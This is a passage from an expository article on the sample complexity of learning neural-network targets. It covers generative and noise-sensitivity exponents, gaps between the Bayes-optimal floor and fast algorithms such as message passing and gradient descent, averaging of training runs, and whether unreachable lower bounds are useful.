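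Picking out large labels amounts to applying a function to the labels before learning. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any such function can achieve. It is 1 for z³ − 3z and at most 2 for every polynomial, so about d examples are enough for a fast algorithm, up to logarithmic factors.

Gradient training can transform labels even when it isn't designed to. After one gradient step on an example, the network's output on that example depends on the label, so a second step on the same example contains products of the label with itself. Changing the loss has a similar effect, because the gradient then contains a transformed version of the label. Researchers showed in 2024 and 2025 that reusing data, changing the loss or slightly perturbing the target each lets training avoid the limit set by the information exponent. The earlier lower bounds were correct, but they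 covered only algorithms that use the label solely by multiplying it with a function of the input.

The generative exponent sets a limit that is harder to get around. When it equals k, and k is at least 2, statistical query algorithms need on the order of d^(k/2) examples. The function z² × e^(−z²) has exponent 4, so they need about d². Defilippis and colleagues describe most functions with an exponent above 2 as fine-tuned, because a small change to the function usually makes the problem easy again, though parities are the notable exception.

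### What noise adds

Even problems with a generative exponent of 2 can have a large gap when the labels are noisy. Defilippis and colleagues study the model

y = √s × σ(w·x) + noise of variance 1

where s is the signal-to-noise ratio and σ is an even function, meaning σ(−z) = σ(z). The noise sensitivity exponent β is the smallest whole number for which σ raised to the power β has a quadratic part. If σ has a quadratic part itself, β is 1. For most other functions it is 2, and for polynomials of degree below 20 it is never more than 2.

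They proved that as s shrinks, finding a direction with better-than-chance correlation to w takes

- on the order of 1/s examples per input in principle
- on the order of 1/s^β examples per input for the best message-passing algorithm

If s = 0.01, β = 2 and the constant factors are 1, the limits are 100 and 10,000 examples per input, or 100,000 and 10 million examples in total for a target with 1,000 inputs. The constants depend on σ, so the actual counts may differ, but halving s still doubles the first limit and quadruples the second.

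The exponent comes from how the algorithm has to use the labels. Message passing starts with no information about the direction, and for an even function the first signal it can use is quadratic. When β is 2, the label has no quadratic part, but its square does. In the square, the signal has size s and the noise has size about 1, so detecting the signal when s is 0.01 takes about (1/0.01)² = 10,000 examples. The best student doesn't need a quadratic signal to start from, because it compares whole candidate directions with all the data at once.

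The same exponent applies to noise-free networks with many hidden units. The other units again act as noise for any one unit, so with p equal units the signal-to-noise ratio of each is about 1/p. Telling the units apart then takes on the order of p examples per input in principle, but message passing needs on the order of p^β. With 100 units and β = 2, that is roughly 100 examples per input in principle and 10,000 for message passing. The p^β rate is a theorem for even activations. For other activations, calculations from statistical physics show a gap whenever β is above 1, but its exact size is not known.

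When units differ in importance, with the readout weight of the k-th unit proportional to 1/k, the best student from the section on as many examples as weights needs four times the data to learn twice as many units. Message passing with β = 2 needs sixteen times the data. Defilippis and colleagues cite a companion result that it takes on the order of k⁴ examples per input to find the k-th unit this way.

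### Training methods that provably come close

These thresholds all concern the best fast algorithms, and ordinary neural-network training might do worse. For targets that depend on only a few directions, *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of gradient descent, which trains a two-layer network one layer at a time, brings the error to zero with a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d, in time that grows slightly faster than d². Every procedure needs a number of examples at least proportional to d, so no method can improve much on how the number of examples grows.

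The proof follows the first layer during the early steps of training, when each hidden unit evolves almost independently of the others. Each step multiplies a unit's weights by a matrix built from the data. This matrix has large eigenvalues in the directions that matter for the target and smaller ones, which come from sampling noise, in the other directions, so the steps mainly strengthen the directions that matter.

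This stage of training needs enough steps to suppress the noise, but not so many that it also suppresses the weaker useful directions. Suppose each step multiplies two useful directions by relative factors of 1 and 0.8, and the noise directions by 0.4. After ten steps, the weaker useful direction is 0.107 times as large as the stronger one, and each noise direction is 0.0001 times as large. Stopping much earlier would leave too much noise, since there are about d noise directions and only two useful ones. After fifty steps, the weaker useful direction has shrunk to 0.00001, all the units point almost the same way, and the network has lost part of the target. Once this stage ends, the second layer learns to combine the units.

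The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, a target that is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of directions, and an activation that behaves like a square near zero. The loss must also make every relevant direction visible in the matrix. If it doesn't, switching to another loss often works. The target can't have a "generative staircase", a structure in which some directions become learnable only after others. Zhang and colleagues call this last condition important and don't know whether their method works without it. The method in the proof also differs from standard training, which updates all layers together.

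*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers every generative exponent k for a single direction. Its gradient method needs about d^(k/2) examples, or d if that is larger. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the statistical query bound, the best known barrier for fast algorithms. The method transforms the labels and perturbs the weights when it computes a gradient, which strengthens the signal near a random start. With k = 4 and 1,000 inputs, it needs on the order of a million examples, a factor of d above the floor of roughly a thousand, while plain online gradient descent needs at least a billion. In simulations with z² × e^(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted.

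### Averaging runs of gradient descent

The theorems compare growth rates, but exact errors can be compared in a quadratic model, one whose hidden units square their inputs, studied by Maillard and colleagues. Besides their fast message-passing algorithm, they tried plain gradient descent from random starting weights on data without label noise. A single run had a higher error than the optimum, but the average of the predictions from many runs had the optimal error.

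If each training run drew a network at random from the posterior, its error would average twice the Bayes-optimal error. The teacher behaves like one more draw, so the squared difference between a student's output and the teacher's is on average twice the variance of the outputs minus twice their covariance. The Bayes-optimal error is the variance minus the covariance. Averaging the outputs of m independent draws reduces the error to (m + 1)/m times the optimum, so five draws give 1.2 times and twenty give 1.05 times. These figures exclude label noise.

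There was no guarantee that gradient descent would sample the posterior, and nobody has proved that it does. The model is also a favourable case, because its rotation symmetry means that a student cannot identify the teacher's individual units and does not need to.

### Runs that stop short

For most other activations, the lowest errors come after the specialisation transition, and the simulations described earlier reached them by starting near the teacher's weights. Barbier and colleagues also ran four algorithms that did not start near those weights: Adam, two methods that sample the posterior, and a generalised version of the message-passing algorithm for the quadratic model.

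Message passing matched the error of the best quadratic approximation to the teacher but could not beat it, because it uses only the linear and quadratic parts of the target. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one of the samplers, quickly reached the same error from random weights and then stayed on a plateau. When the readout weights were all equal, or each took one of four values, the time it needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs. When the hidden weights were +1 or −1, the sampler used for that case found the teacher's units only if it started near them.

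Adam followed a similar course. For tanh(2u), its error plateaued close to that of the best unspecialised student, 0.103 in the earlier table of activations. For ReLU, it plateaued at twice the error of the best unspecialised student, the level expected of a single draw from the posterior. A wider student removed part of this excess. With a teacher of 100 hidden units and a student of 500, Adam reached about 1.2 times the error of the best unspecialised student, as if the student averaged five draws. Even with the extra width, Adam did not get past the plateau to the error of a specialised network.

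The noise sensitivity exponent may explain the result for tanh(2u), for which β is 2. If the rate of p² examples per input dimension still held when the width p is proportional to d, fast specialisation would need on the order of d³ examples, but these experiments used on the order of d². The rate is only a conjecture for such activations, and Defilippis and colleagues derived their results for networks much narrower than the input.

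The results were less clear when the readout weights were Gaussian. Barbier and colleagues found no sign of hardness for standard algorithms, but they call their tests inconclusive and recommend larger ones. Nguyen and Barbier's student-width experiment, in which Adam found nearly all the teacher's units, also fits the view that unequal weights make training easier.

These experiments use a few hundred inputs at most, and they can't rule out an algorithm that nobody has tried. But the exponential slowdown is strong evidence against the tested methods. More computing time would not make them work in large networks, though more data might.

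### Is an unreachable floor useful?

One could object that a lower bound is useless if no feasible method attains it. It does not help an engineer to know that 188 noisy examples might be enough to identify a hidden parity if the calculation takes 40,000 years. On this view, theorists should work out what fast algorithms can do instead of studying lower bounds.

The objection is strongest where the gap is large. For noisy parities, the floor is almost no help in predicting what anyone will achieve, and the computational evidence is a better guide. For the +1/−1 perceptron, the floor is off by 20% in the number of examples, so someone deciding how much data to collect could use either threshold and get a similar answer.

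If a model's error is already at the floor, only more data or better inputs will lower it, however large the computer and whatever optimisers or other algorithms people invent later. But a computational threshold can change quickly, as the one based on the information exponent did. For z³ − 3z with 1,000 inputs, people thought gradient training needed on the order of a million examples until they reused the data. The floor stayed on the order of a thousand, which was a reason to look for an improvement.

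Maleki and colleagues think computational limits have practical value too, since people can stop tuning a class of methods once it is proven to fail. But they list making such results useful in practice among the open questions, partly because an algorithm that is fast in theory may still be impractical. By one estimate, the sixth level of the sum-of-squares hierarchy, one of the strongest known families of polynomial-time algorithms, would need about a petabyte of memory for a problem with 100 variables.

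For the perceptron, the formula that gives the Bayes-optimal error also shows where message passing will stop. Theorists who leave out the Bayes-optimal error would therefore lose the easiest way to find the gap between the two.
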